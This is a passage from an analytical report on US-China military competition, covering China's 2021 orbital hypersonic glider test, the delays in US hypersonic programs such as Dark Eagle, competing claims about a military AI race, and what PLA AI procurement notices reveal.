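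Garthoff criticises American analysts for almost never considering that the Soviet threat might partly be a reaction to American policy. In 1981, as the United States was rearming, Soviet intelligence began an unparalleled alert for a surprise nuclear attack. The alert peaked in late 1983. Cirincione argues that China, too, is expanding its nuclear forces largely in response to American weapons and missile defences. He may be right about the motive, but he offers little direct evidence of Chinese leaders' thinking. A response can also make a threat less likely, which is the purpose of deterrence. To know which effect to expect, a government needs to understand what its rival fears as well as what the rival is building.

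## Was there a hypersonic weapons gap after China's 2021 test?

On 27 July 2021 a Chinese rocket carried a hypersonic glide vehicle into low orbit. The glider, an unpowered craft that manoeuvres at more than five times the speed of sound, circled the globe and came down about two dozen miles from its target. *China Tested Hypersonic Capability, U.S. Says* (Bugos, 2021) traces this account to American intelligence sources who spoke to the Financial Times, which published the story on 16 October. Pentagon officials had been warning since at least 2018 that China and Russia had hypersonic weapons and the United States had no equivalent. They were right that China and Russia were first, but it is much less clear that this left the United States militarily worse off.

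### "Very close" to a Sputnik moment

China denied testing a weapon, and its Foreign Ministry said the flight was a routine test of whether a spacecraft could be reused. Tracy (2021), in *De-hyping China's Missile Test*, calls that explanation questionable, but it isn't absurd. A reusable spacecraft also has to glide back from orbit, as the Space Shuttle did, so Chinese engineers could have learned about both spacecraft and weapons from one flight. The Financial Times later reported that a second test took place on 13 August, but gave no details.

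On 27 October General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Bloomberg Television that he didn't know if the test was "quite a Sputnik moment" but thought it was "very close to that". Axios' *Top general* included only the second half of the remark in its headline. Joshua Pollack, a weapons expert at the Middlebury Institute, told Axios that the comparison was wrong because Sputnik had been a Soviet first, whereas the United States had been gliding vehicles back from orbit for decades.

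The Financial Times reported that the test had surprised intelligence officials. Admiral Charles Richard, who commanded American nuclear forces, said it had not surprised him. Tracy argues that it shouldn't have surprised anyone, since Chinese engineers had published work on orbital weapons and the army had paraded a shorter-range glide missile, the DF-17, in 2019. Tracy also cites Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall, who had raised the possibility of Chinese strikes from space in September. But Kendall said afterwards that people had read too much into his remarks and that he had only meant such weapons were feasible. Analysts could well have known that China was interested in the technology without expecting a test that summer.

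### How the weapon works

An ordinary ICBM burns its engines for a few minutes and releases a warhead, which coasts through space on a high arc and falls on its target. Once the engines stop, gravity determines nearly all of the path, so a defender who briefly tracks the warhead can calculate where it will land.

A fractional orbital bombardment system puts the weapon into a low orbit instead. A small engine later slows the weapon so that it drops to earth, normally before completing a full orbit. A Chinese system could therefore take the longer route to the United States over Antarctica, while most American early-warning radars face the Arctic. The Soviet Union developed such a system in the 1960s to get past proposed American missile defences, deployed it, and later abandoned it.

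A rocket also launches a boost-glide weapon, but usually releases it at a lower altitude. The glider's shape generates lift, so it can skim through the upper atmosphere and turn. This idea is old too. Tracy dates the first design to the late 1930s, and in the 1960s the United States spent the equivalent of more than $5 billion on a glider called Dyna-Soar before cancelling it for lack of a practical use. In 2021 China apparently combined the two ideas by dropping a glider from orbit.

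Any long-range warhead is fast, though people often cite speed as the reason gliders are dangerous. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a glider does not travel faster than a ballistic warhead. Verschuren (2021), in *China's Hypersonic Weapons Tests Don't Have to Be a Sputnik Moment*, adds that a glider is slower on average because it flies through air and loses more speed whenever it turns.

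A glider's real advantages are its low altitude and its ability to turn. The curve of the earth hides low objects from radar. If *R* is the earth's radius (6,371 km) and *h* is the object's height, a radar on the ground can first see it at a distance of

*d* = *R* arccos(*R* / (*R* + *h*))

The table applies this formula to typical heights. The travel times are rough figures for an attack on the continental United States from China.

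| | Ordinary ICBM | Orbital weapon, southern route | Glider on a northern route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical height | 1,000 km | 150 km | 50 km |
| Ground radar can see it from | 3,400 km | 1,400 km | 800 km |
| Travel time | 30 minutes | an hour | somewhat over 30 minutes |
| When a defender can predict the target | soon after the engines stop | after it leaves orbit | late, because it can still turn |

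A glider moving at 3 km a second, about nine times the speed of sound, would cover the last 800 km to its target in under five minutes. The Congressional Research Service's *Hypersonic Weapons* (2025) warns that detecting it this late might leave time for only one attempt to shoot it down.

Besides radar, the United States has satellites with infrared sensors that can detect a rocket launch anywhere and, Verschuren argues, would also detect an orbital weapon firing its engine to descend. The satellites are much worse at tracking the glider in flight. Michael Griffin, then the Pentagon's head of research, said in 2018 that hypersonic targets were 10 to 20 times dimmer than the objects American satellites normally tracked. So the United States would probably know who had launched a missile but might not know where it was going. That is enough to threaten retaliation but not to intercept the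 weapon. The warning could be less clear for an orbital weapon, because its launch might look like an ordinary space launch.

### Defences that could not stop the old missiles

Critics mainly argue that China did not need a new weapon to get through American defences. The United States built its homeland system to stop a few simple missiles from a country like North Korea. Verschuren notes that the system has performed imperfectly even in tests, and that the Pentagon's 2019 review of missile defence said the United States relied on nuclear deterrence against China's larger force. If China launched a large ICBM attack, most of the warheads would arrive whether or not they could manoeuvre.

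This argument is very strong for the defences that existed in 2021. Tracy goes further, arguing that a weapon able to evade better defences would make nuclear war less likely, since each side would still fear the other's retaliation. That is plausible if China wants only to be able to strike back, but less reassuring if a glider could arrive from the south and destroy command centres before American leaders had decided what to do. Such an attack would have to be very large to prevent retaliation, though, because American submarines would survive it, and so many rockets launched into orbit at once would be hard to mistake for anything but an attack.

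Since then, the United States has become more ambitious about missile defence. In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered plans for a shield, now called Golden Dome, against missiles from "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries". Experts disagree about whether it can work at an acceptable cost. If it does, gliders and orbital weapons will be more useful to China than they were in 2021. Several analysts thought China was preparing for such a shield. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment said within days of the disclosure that the test was "almost certainly" motivated by fear of a breakthrough in American defences. He inferred this motive from the technology, but the inference is natural because a glider offers China little against defences that its ICBMs can already beat.

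### Shorter-range gliders

The case for worry is stronger in the western Pacific. The DF-17 has an estimated range of 1,500 to 2,000 km, enough to reach American bases in Japan but not Guam. American forces in the region do rely on shooting down incoming missiles, and an attack might involve dozens of missiles with conventional warheads rather than hundreds of nuclear ones.

Suppose that China fires ten missiles at an airfield, and each attempt to intercept one has a 70% chance of success. If the defenders have time for two independent attempts at each missile, they will stop 91% of them on average, and about one will get through. If the missiles are gliders and there is time for only one attempt at each, an average of three will get through. The 70% figure is invented, and a glider would probably be harder to hit than an ordinary warhead, which would make the difference larger.

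In this example a glider is worth about three ordinary ballistic missiles. That is a real advantage, but China could also have gained it by building three times as many ordinary missiles. The better choice depends on what each type costs. The example also assumes that the airfield has defences. James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks the Army's THAAD interceptors could plausibly be adapted to stop gliders, but each battery protects only a small area.

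Verschuren also warns that because China's gliders can carry nuclear warheads, a country under attack might not know whether an incoming one was nuclear. The United States and China also had few channels for clearing up a misunderstanding in a crisis. The danger of a misunderstanding would exist even if both countries had the same number of gliders.

### Dark Eagle

The United States had started building its own hypersonic weapons well before the Chinese test. It had studied them since the early 2000s, and Congress sped up the work in a law for fiscal 2019. The Army began its Long-Range Hypersonic Weapon, now called Dark Eagle, that year. On 7 October 2021, nine days before the Financial Times story, it finished delivering launchers and other equipment to the first unit. Defense News noted in the headline of *'Dark Eagle' has landed* that the delivery did not include the missiles.

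Dark Eagle is a two-stage rocket with a glider on top, and its reported range is 1,725 miles (about 2,800 km). A battery has four launchers and up to eight missiles, all with conventional warheads. The Army had planned three flight tests before putting the first battery into service in fiscal 2023. On 21 October 2021, while the Chinese test was still in the news, the booster failed before it could release the glider. The first test of the whole missile, in June 2022, also failed. In 2023, problems found before launch stopped two more tests.

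The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Army's Long-Range Hypersonic Weapon (LRHW)* (2026) reports that a missile finally flew the whole course in June 2024, more than 2,000 miles from Hawaii to the Marshall Islands, and that the Army fired one from its own launcher for the first time that December. According to Nelson's *Behind Dark Eagle* (2026), the Army and Navy launched another from Cape Canaveral on 26 March 2026, and five days later the Army awarded a $2.7 billion contract for Dark Eagle.

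The Army repeatedly said that the first battery was nearly complete. Bloomberg Government's *US Army Says It's On Track to Deploy First US Hypersonic Weapon* (2025) reported in mid-December 2025 that the Army expected to finish by the end of the month. In March 2026, Lieutenant General Frank Lozano, who ran the Army's missile programs, said it was "within a few weeks". In July, when Congress's audit office put the delay at more than two years, an Army spokesman was still describing the battery as moving through "fielding, training, and integration", according to Roaten's *GAO flags US Army missile programme delays*. On 30 November 2026, Forces News' *Much-delayed Dark Eagle hypersonic long-range missile ready to go, says US General* quoted an interview in which Lozano declared the battery "fully fielded", about three years late.

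The missile is in service, but in March 2026 the Pentagon's independent testing office said it would not have enough data until early 2027 to judge how well it works in combat, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Test Office Needs More Data On New Hypersonic Missile* (2026). TWZ's *Pentagon Still Unsure About Lethality Of Dark Eagle Hypersonic Missile* explains that the testers had also raised the possibility that some targets would take several missiles to destroy. A battery has eight missiles, so it might be able to attack only two or three such targets before reloading.

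Reloading would be slow and expensive. The Navy uses the same missile, and the Government Accountability Office's *Navy Ship Modernization* (2026) puts its average cost at about $67 million. The factory can make at most six or seven a year, though the goal is 12. The auditors found that the missiles took more labour than expected, that kits arrived with parts missing, and that the company had given instructions written like engineering specifications to workers just out of high school. The two services plan to buy 272 missiles together, which would take more than 22 years even at the target rate.

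For fiscal 2027 the Army asked for $446.6 million to continue developing Dark Eagle and $301.8 million to buy it. The total of $748 million was down from $866 million the year before. The Army plans to have a second battery in early 2027, armed with a slightly modified missile. As of January 2026, that missile had not flown, and the design of the third battery's missiles was not final.

### The Air Force and Navy

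The Air Force cancelled one glide weapon in 2020 to save money for another, the AGM-183 ARRW. The ARRW failed its first three flight tests, passed several in 2022, and failed again in March 2023. Its last test flight was in March 2024, and the Air Force would not discuss the result. The Air Force then stopped asking for development money, but in its fiscal 2026 budget it requested $387 million to buy an undisclosed number of the missiles. It is now putting more money into a hypersonic cruise missile called HACM, which has an engine and is small enough for a B-52 to carry 20 or more. It requested $803 million for HACM in fiscal 2026, up from the $467 million it received the year before.

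The Navy is fitting its version of the Dark Eagle missile to three Zumwalt-class destroyers. The auditors found in July 2026 that this work was 24 months behind schedule and that the first test launch from a ship had slipped from 2025 to 2027. Submarines are due to carry the missile in the early 2030s. In October, the Navy's plans for a missile storage facility at its weapons station in Yorktown, Virginia, became public (Gossrow 2026, *U.S. Navy to Build Hypersonic Weapon Facility at NWS Yorktown*).

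### Was it a disadvantage to be second?

China paraded the DF-17 about seven years before the US Army had a complete Dark Eagle battery. A parade does not prove that a weapon works, but the Congressional Research Service now describes the DF-17 as deployed. But the service's May 2026 primer still mentioned only reports of a test of the orbital glider, so China's lead in that weapon may consist of one or two flights.

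The two countries were also trying to build different weapons. An American glider with a conventional warhead has to land very close to its target, while Acton estimates that a nuclear one would be effective even if it were 10 or 100 times less accurate. The stricter accuracy requirement explains some of the American delay, but not the tests in which the booster failed before the glider separated. It also explains less if the DF-17 carries a conventional warhead, which China would need to hit an airfield without starting a nuclear war.

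The Pentagon's handling of hypersonic weapons did not look like the usual response to a Sputnik moment. In August 2025 the Congressional Research Service found that the Pentagon had no formal acquisition programs for them, which suggested that it had not settled their missions or long-term funding. Its request for hypersonic research had also fallen, from $6.9 billion in fiscal 2025 to $3.9 billion in fiscal 2026. The Pentagon may have had good reasons to build prototypes before committing itself, but if the need had been urgent, one would expect it to have known what the weapons were for.

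American gliders are also an odd response to Chinese ones, because a glider can't shoot down another glider. In fiscal 2026 the programs aimed specifically at tracking and intercepting hypersonic missiles were due to receive about $500 million, roughly an eighth of what the Pentagon wanted for hypersonic weapons. The main new interceptor is not due until 2032, and even that date depends on extra money from Congress. Better interceptors or stronger aircraft shelters would probably be more useful to an air base in Japan than a Dark Eagle battery.

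The best argument for Dark Eagle as a response to the DF-17 is that it might destroy the DF-17 launchers before they fire. General John Hyten, a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, named mobile missiles among the targets that hypersonic weapons could reach when other forces could not. The Army would have to find the launchers first, and would have few missiles to use against them. If it could reliably find and destroy them, Chinese commanders would have a reason to fire the DF-17s early in a crisis, before losing them, and the Americans would have a reason to strike even earlier.

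## Who says the United States is losing a military AI race, and on what grounds?

People who warn that the United States is losing a military AI race to China seldom name a weapon, whereas Pentagon officials who warned about hypersonic missiles named a particular kind, and flight tests could show whether they were right. Many who warn about AI also accept that the United States is ahead for now, which is the official American view. In January 2026 the War Department, as the Trump administration now calls the Defense Department, announced a strategy to "extend our lead in military AI deployment". In September President Trump said, "We are leading China, and all others".

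### Four different claims

The warnings make four different claims, and only the first contradicts the official view.

| Claim | Could it be true if the United States leads today? | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| China is ahead | No | Compare what the two armed forces have in service |
| China will be ahead | Yes | Check whether the trends behind the forecast continue |
| China adopts faster | Yes | Measure how long each side takes to get a new model into military use |
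| We cannot afford to lose | Yes | Work out what the country in second place would suffer |

The last claim is about the stakes, so its truth does not depend on whether the United States is ahead.

### From China's plan to the AI commission

In July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. That November Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, told a conference in Washington that China would catch up by 2020, be better than the United States by 2025 and dominate the AI industry by 2030. Schmidt was presenting the plan's own targets for those years as a forecast, and the forecast was about industry rather than armed forces.

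The Washington think tank CNAS (2019) made a more careful argument about military power. During the Cold War, the United States used better technology to make up for the Soviet Union's larger forces. The Soviets never matched that technology, but "the same may not be true for China", whose technology was improving as fast as its economy was growing.

By then Congress had set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, with Schmidt as chairman and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, as vice chairman. In its final report in 2021, the commission wrote that China "possesses the might, talent, and ambition to surpass the United States" in AI within a decade if current trends did not change. This is a conditional forecast, and it implies that the United States was ahead in 2021.

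In June 2021 the Senate approved about $250 billion for semiconductors, AI and other technology, according to DW's *US has lost AI race with China, ex-Pentagon chief says* (2021). President Joe Biden said that the "starting gun" had gone off in a competition to win the century. Four months later, a former Pentagon official said the United States had already lost the AI race to China.

### Nicolas Chaillan's "done deal"

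Nicolas Chaillan, the first chief software officer of the US Air Force, announced his resignation on LinkedIn in early September 2021. He complained that the Pentagon had wasted his time and his 22 years of experience, and that it put officers who knew nothing about information technology in charge of software programs. According to Overt Defense's *Former Air Force Chief Software Officer*, he and Lauren Knausenberger, the Air Force department's chief information officer, had been left "largely unempowered".

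In October he gave the Financial Times his first interview since leaving. "We have no competing fighting chance against China in 15 to 20 years," he said, adding that in his opinion it was "already over". He said cyber defences in some government departments were at "kindergarten level" and he had resigned in protest at the slow pace of change. The newspaper also reported that he blamed long debates about AI ethics and Google's reluctance to work with the Pentagon. He said Chinese companies had to work with their government and were investing heavily without regard to ethics.

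Nearly all of this evidence was about the United States. Chaillan knew the Pentagon's software programs firsthand, so his account of them deserves weight. But he named no Chinese weapon or military unit that used AI better than its American counterpart. The Pentagon might be slow and still be faster than the PLA, which also has a bureaucracy.

A reporter put the claim to Raj Iyer, the Army's chief information officer, at the Association of the US Army's annual meeting. "It's absolutely not true," Iyer said, according to Breaking Defense's *'Absolutely Not True'*. He pointed to the Pentagon's close ties with industry and the intelligence it shared with allies. The Chinese, he said, were "operating in a vacuum" and relied on cyberattacks to find out what the Americans had. He conceded they were very good at using AI to control people, but said the US government and its industrial partners had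 "the best AI technology".

Iyer's answer had its own weaknesses. Chaillan's main complaint was that the Pentagon failed to use good technology, and saying that American technology was the best did not rebut that. A rival that steals designs is also not really working in isolation. Iyer offered no more evidence about the PLA than Chaillan had.

Chaillan then wrote on LinkedIn, "I never said we lost." He explained that the United States would have no chance of winning in 15 years "if we don't wake up NOW". This implied that defeat was still avoidable, which is hard to reconcile with the interview, in which the Financial Times quoted him as saying that it was "already over". He also strengthened his claim about China's lead, insisting that China was "leading in AI and Cyber NOW", and not in ten years "as some reports mention".

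### "Already ahead"

Few prominent speakers have said as flatly as Chaillan that China leads now. Gary Roughead, a retired admiral who once headed the US Navy, came close in August 2024, when he wrote in an Air Force Times article about the "military AI race" that "in many respects, China is already ahead".

Roughead's evidence was about ships and aircraft. China's navy had grown by 30 ships in a year while the American navy added two, and China was building 100 J-20 fighters a year. The United States was building about 135 F-35s, but only 60 to 70 were for its own Air Force. These figures are a good reason to worry about shipyards, but they don't measure AI capability, and he wrote in the same article that Chinese ships, aircraft and technology were "not as good as ours". He was urging Congress to pay for two new fighter programs, which he called AI-powered.

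In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, the former Pentagon official Mark Beall said that Chinese breakthroughs "have unfortunately erased our lead". He cited the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models matched what American ones could do "merely months ago" at a tenth of the cost. But that still left DeepSeek months behind, so Beall's evidence showed that the American lead had become short, and perhaps cheap to close. He also recalled watching from the Pentagon as Xi Jinping gave his 2018 New Year speech with a popular book on machine learning, *The Master Algorithm*, on the shelf behind him. Beall and his colleagues took the book as a very clear sign of the stakes, though it was at most a sign that Xi was interested in AI.

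Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, makes a better version of this argument. Developers distill a model by training a new one on its answers, which gives the new model much of the original's ability at lower cost. The Pentagon builds on models that American companies also release to the public, so a rival can distill them without breaking into a military system. On this view, the United States has an edge but cannot easily keep it.

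Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, changed his position much as Chaillan had. In November 2025 he told the Financial Times that China was "going to win the AI race", and mentioned its cheaper energy and lighter regulation. Within hours he issued a statement that China was "nanoseconds behind".

### "China adopts faster"

In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Michael Horowitz worried that American companies might lead the world in breakthroughs while the government was slow to use them because of its bureaucracy, budgeting systems and friction between president and Congress. China, he said, might "get there later, but adopt the upside faster". FPRI's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs. China's Diffusion Model* (2026) similarly calls bureaucratic friction America's "Achilles' heel" and describes scale as the dimension that China exploits well.

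Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, gave a reason why China might be quicker in GovCIO Media's *U.S. Faces New Era of AI-Driven Conflict with China*: when the Chinese make something a national priority, "they can dictate top down". That is plausible, but an order does not guarantee that a brigade will use the software well, and leaders who punish bad news may be slow to learn that the software doesn't work.

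Another argument for the adoption claim is that armed forces take years to absorb a new technology. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* concludes from this that America's "sliver of a lead" in models is "effectively meaningless" in military terms. If so, a Chinese lead of a few months would be meaningless too. The argument shows why adoption matters, but not which country is adopting faster. The article also quotes Carlos Perez, a security specialist, who points out that China has models it does not release, so the real gap "may be smaller or larger" than public comparisons suggest.

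Chaillan's complaint fits this category better than the one he chose. The Pentagon's boast of January 2026 also belongs here, because it was about a lead in deployment. In support of such a lead, Michael told senators in May 2026 that 1.4 million of the department's 3 million people had used its new AI platform, according to the War Department. That is fast adoption of an office tool, but the platform was then only on unclassified networks, so the number is little evidence of how widely AI is used in weapons or command posts.

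### "No prize for second place"

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites this as a sign of how firmly the idea of a race has taken hold in the United States. In the War Department's announcement of the launch of its AI platform, Michael said there was "no prize for second place in the global race for AI dominance".

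*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sets out the reasoning behind the strongest version of the claim that second place would be dangerous. At some point AI systems may do most AI research. The country with the better systems would then improve them faster, so even a small lead would grow. It could use those systems to design weapons and defences that its rivals could not match, and perhaps to disable their nuclear forces. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a lead of "mere months could be decisive". Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has argued that democracies must have better models than China "if we want to prevail".

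This argument conflicts with the one about slow adoption, because a lead of a few months cannot be decisive and militarily meaningless at the same time. Someone could hold that the lead is meaningless now and will become decisive once AI improves itself, but then the warning depends on a forecast about AI and very little on what the PLA has today.

Alex Karp heads Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the Pentagon. He relies more on assumptions about the rival's intentions. In a 2023 New York Times essay, he argued that America's adversaries would not pause to debate the merits of AI weapons. Even if he is right, a country that pauses to test a weapon will not necessarily end up with a worse one.

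Michael spoke again in August 2026, at an event in Washington held by the news site Breitbart. The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti reported his remarks in *Китай может обойти США в технологической гонке по ИИ, заявили в Пентагоне* (2026) ("China may overtake the US in the AI technology race, the Pentagon said"). In the sentence it quoted, Michael said that if the United States did not lead in this field, its military and economic superiority would be at risk and the century would turn out differently. A second Russian report, Aleshin (2026), *В Пентагоне признали, что Китай может обогнать США в технологической гонке*, gave the same quotation, attributed it to the Pentagon's official website, and said in its headline that the Pentagon had "admitted" that China might pull ahead. The quoted sentence is a conditional warning and does not support either headline, though Michael may have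 said something closer to them elsewhere in the interview.

### Who gains from the warnings?

Several of the people who give these warnings work for organisations that would profit if Washington acted on them. The 2021 commission included senior figures from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. All four companies were among the suppliers in the 2026 deals to put AI on the Pentagon's classified networks, described in the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*. The Pentagon said that it and the companies "share the conviction" that American leadership in AI is indispensable to national security. In December 2025 Michael discussed how to gain an AI advantage over China with the investor Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, and the heads of C3 AI and Booz Allen Hamilton, which both sell AI services to the government. The panel's transcript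 is in the Reagan Foundation's *Deterrence by Design* (2025).

Schmidt has founded a company that makes military drones. He also chairs the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group that carries on much of what the commission did and has Work on its board of advisers (Lyons, Ryseff and colleagues, *Offset X Evolved*, 2025). After the interview, Chaillan founded Ask Sage, which sells AI tools to government agencies, so the company is poor evidence of his motives in 2021.

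These interests don't refute the warnings, just as the US Army's and Navy's budget interests didn't refute their low missile estimate of August 1960. People who know a technology well often make money from it, so excluding them would exclude much of the expertise. Iyer had an interest too, since he was defending the department that employed him. An interest is a reason not to take a speaker's word for something, but it has no bearing on figures that others can check, such as Roughead's count of ships.

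The companies also don't all have the same interests. Amodei and Huang both say that the United States must stay ahead, but they disagree about export controls. Amodei used the race to argue for stricter controls on exports of AI chips to China. Huang, whose company makes the chips, has argued that the United States will win by getting developers everywhere to use American technology, and that the controls work against this.

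### A third gap?

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, has compared the warnings about Chinese AI with the bomber and missile gaps. He is an insider who spent his last years in uniform trying to get the Pentagon to use more AI, and he is a senior adviser to Schmidt's policy group.

The comparison with the missile gap fits in some ways. Symington compared what the Soviets could build with what the Pentagon planned to build, and Chaillan compared China's ambitions with the Pentagon's daily frustrations. In both periods, secrecy let speakers fill in the missing half of the comparison with assumptions. Rendall and colleagues add that because AI is so hard to count, two governments may reach very different conclusions about who is stronger.

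The AI warnings differ from the missile gap claims in two large ways. First, the missile gap claims came from official intelligence estimates with numbers and dates, which photographs could eventually disprove. The AI warnings mostly contradict or go beyond the official view, and few contain a number that a satellite could check. They may therefore be weaker than the missile gap claims and yet last longer. Second, as CNAS pointed out in 2019, China has a far stronger technology industry than the Soviet Union had, so a forecast that it will catch up is more plausible.

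### Is it an arms race?

Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who works at CNAS, objected to the word "race" in a 2021 article, *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*. Scholars usually reserve the term "arms race" for rivals that increase their military spending or forces unusually fast in response to each other. Scharre cited an estimate that the Pentagon was spending about $5 billion a year on AI research, less than 1% of its budget. He also argued that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile, so countries will adopt it for many purposes whatever their rivals do.

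One reply is that spending is a poor measure of software. Companies pay for most AI research, and the budget for a new fighter may include AI that isn't listed separately. Scharre's figure is also from 2020, and AI is now one of the Pentagon's six research priorities. These are fair objections to using the figure today, but they also make it harder to prove that a race exists.

Scharre still worried that fear of falling behind would lead each side to field AI systems before testing them properly, which could happen at any level of spending. His argument does not establish who is ahead, because one country can fall behind another even when neither is racing.

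### Whose race is it?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the story of a US-China race to AGI is largely a Western one. American companies, officials and writers say that China is racing to build superhuman AI, but he finds little evidence that the Chinese government is making an all-out attempt. He thinks the story is dangerous because it could push China into a race it had not joined. He still accepts as "plausible", in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, that the leading country could one day make its advantage permanent.

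Rendall and colleagues agree that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". But China could start later, and a government that had started in secret would look much the same from outside. Some Chinese companies also have such ambitions. Amadori and colleagues cite a report that Alibaba's chief executive has made AGI the company's main goal. A company's goal isn't a state program, but in 1957 American analysts had no evidence even that explicit about Soviet plans for 500 missiles.

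Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is strongest against the claim that China is racing to AGI and that the United States must therefore get there first. It is much weaker against narrower warnings about drones or targeting software, because the PLA could be working hard on both without anyone in Beijing trying to build AGI.

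## What do Chinese military procurement records show?

To buy software from companies it has never dealt with, the PLA has to tell them what it wants, so it publishes requests for proposal (RFPs), or invitations to bid, and later names the winners. These notices are probably the best public evidence for the narrower warnings about Chinese drones and targeting software. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has studied thousands of them. The notices leave little doubt that the PLA wants AI for almost every kind of military task and is paying many suppliers for it, but they contain very little information about how well any of it works.

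### From a request to a working weapon

A new military technology has to pass through several stages before it is useful, and evidence that it has reached one stage does not show that it has reached the next. The table lists the stages in order.

| Rung | What evidence at this rung establishes | What may still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A unit wants the product | Nobody may be able to make it |
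| Award | A supplier has agreed to provide it | The supplier may fail or run late |
| Delivery | The unit has received something | It may not do what the contract required |
| Trial | It worked at least once, in conditions somebody chose | It may fail in other conditions |
| Fielded system | Ordinary units have it | They may not trust it or know how to use it |
| Effective use | It helps the force against a resisting enemy | The enemy may adapt |

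The American Dark Eagle missile took about seven years to reach the fifth rung, and the Pentagon's testers still lack the data to judge whether it has reached the sixth. A Chinese analyst who had read only the early contracts would have concluded that the United States had a hypersonic weapon years before it did.

Software can move toward military use faster than a missile can, because a unit can install a finished program in a day. But installation only completes delivery, and the unit still has to find out whether the program works.

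### The contracts of 2020

CSET's first large study, *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), is now mainly of historical interest. It examined 66,207 records that PLA units and state-owned defence companies had published between April and November 2020, including 18,354 public notices of contracts for equipment ranging from toilet seats to combat drones. The researchers searched the contract names for 14 terms such as "intelligent" and "unmanned", which gave 523 matches, and removed 180 that had little to do with AI. The remaining 343 made up 1.9% of the public contract notices. Among contracts from the PLA's own service branches, the share was about 5%.

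About a third of the 343 contracts were for intelligent or autonomous vehicles, mostly aircraft, and nearly a fifth were for intelligence and surveillance. The 205 with a listed price averaged $240,000, and the largest was worth $3 million. All this evidence shows only that contracts were awarded. Fedasiuk and colleagues hedged by writing that the PLA had "ostensibly received" what it ordered.

The researchers were less careful in estimating spending. They estimated that the PLA spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, which matches 1.9% of an equipment budget they put at about $86 billion. But 1.9% is the share of contracts that were for AI, and that share counts a contract for ball bearings as much as one for a combat drone. The AI contracts with a listed price came to only about $49 million. The researchers called their estimate a minimum, since secret projects probably cost the most.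 That may be true, but if AI contracts were smaller than the average equipment contract, an estimate based on the public records would be lower. The estimate matters because it led them to conclude that China was spending roughly as much on military AI as the United States.

### Who wins the contracts

The second study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), used 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024 to identify who was supplying the PLA. It found 1,560 organisations that had won at least one contract. Of the 15 that had won the most, 11 were state-owned companies or research institutions with ties to the defence sector. China Electronics Technology Group won 90 contracts, the most of any state-owned company.

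Newer companies were also winning many contracts. The researchers looked more closely at the 338 organisations with two or more contracts, and nearly three quarters of these were companies that reported no state ownership. Together they won 764 contracts, more than the state-owned companies did. But the average contract for a state-owned company was worth about $747,000, more than four times the average for the newcomers. Some of the newcomers probably have undisclosed ties to the state.

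These contracts were as small as the ones from 2020. The 2,090 notices that listed a price totaled $535.5 million over two years, an average of about $256,000. China's military budget is several hundred billion dollars a year. The number of notices rose about 20%, from 1,039 between May and December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, though McFaul and colleagues give the increase as 16%.

Some of these purchases may have been fairly ordinary computing. The study counted any contract that "may involve" AI systems, hardware that could run them, or the collection and processing of data, and its keywords included "data", "server" and "drone". A narrower definition gives a much smaller number. *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025), by the commercial data firm Datenna, found 1,617 tenders by searching more than 850,000 procurement records for two Chinese words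 meaning "smart" and "intelligent".

For one product in the CSET study, there is evidence of military use as well as an award. Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker founded in 2016, sold its TB-001 combat drone to the PLA Rocket Force, which has flown it on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. The flights, not the award notices, show that the drone was fielded. They don't show that it relies heavily on AI, because a drone can fly a long patrol with a pilot on the ground and very little AI on board.

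### What the PLA asks for

The third and largest collection covers the earliest stage of procurement. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) gathered more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. Some of the documents did not invite bids and only disclosed that a unit intended to buy something. Most of the requests the researchers reviewed had fairly small budgets, and suppliers often had three to six months to deliver. None was for a major weapons system. The researchers think many were for prototypes and experiments.

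One buyer wanted a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. The request shows that somebody in the PLA wants this capability and has thought about its scale, but not that any company offered to build the system or that the buyer had 80 aircraft to connect to it. It also doesn't show how autonomous the aircraft would be, which matters because sending 80 drones along programmed routes is much easier than getting them to coordinate an attack while an enemy jams their radios.

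Several units asked for decision-support software. One wanted a program that would record the time, place and circumstances of certain events and predict "the future direction of such events". Others wanted to collect news and social media posts for similar purposes. So the PLA is clearly interested in forecasting crises from public information, perhaps partly because, as Probasco and colleagues note, it doesn't trust its officers' judgement. But software could meet these requirements and still predict badly. An enemy could also feed it false stories. Recorded Future (2025), a company that analyses security threats, judged that the PLA is probably already worried about foreign intelligence services using generative AI to mislead its analysts.

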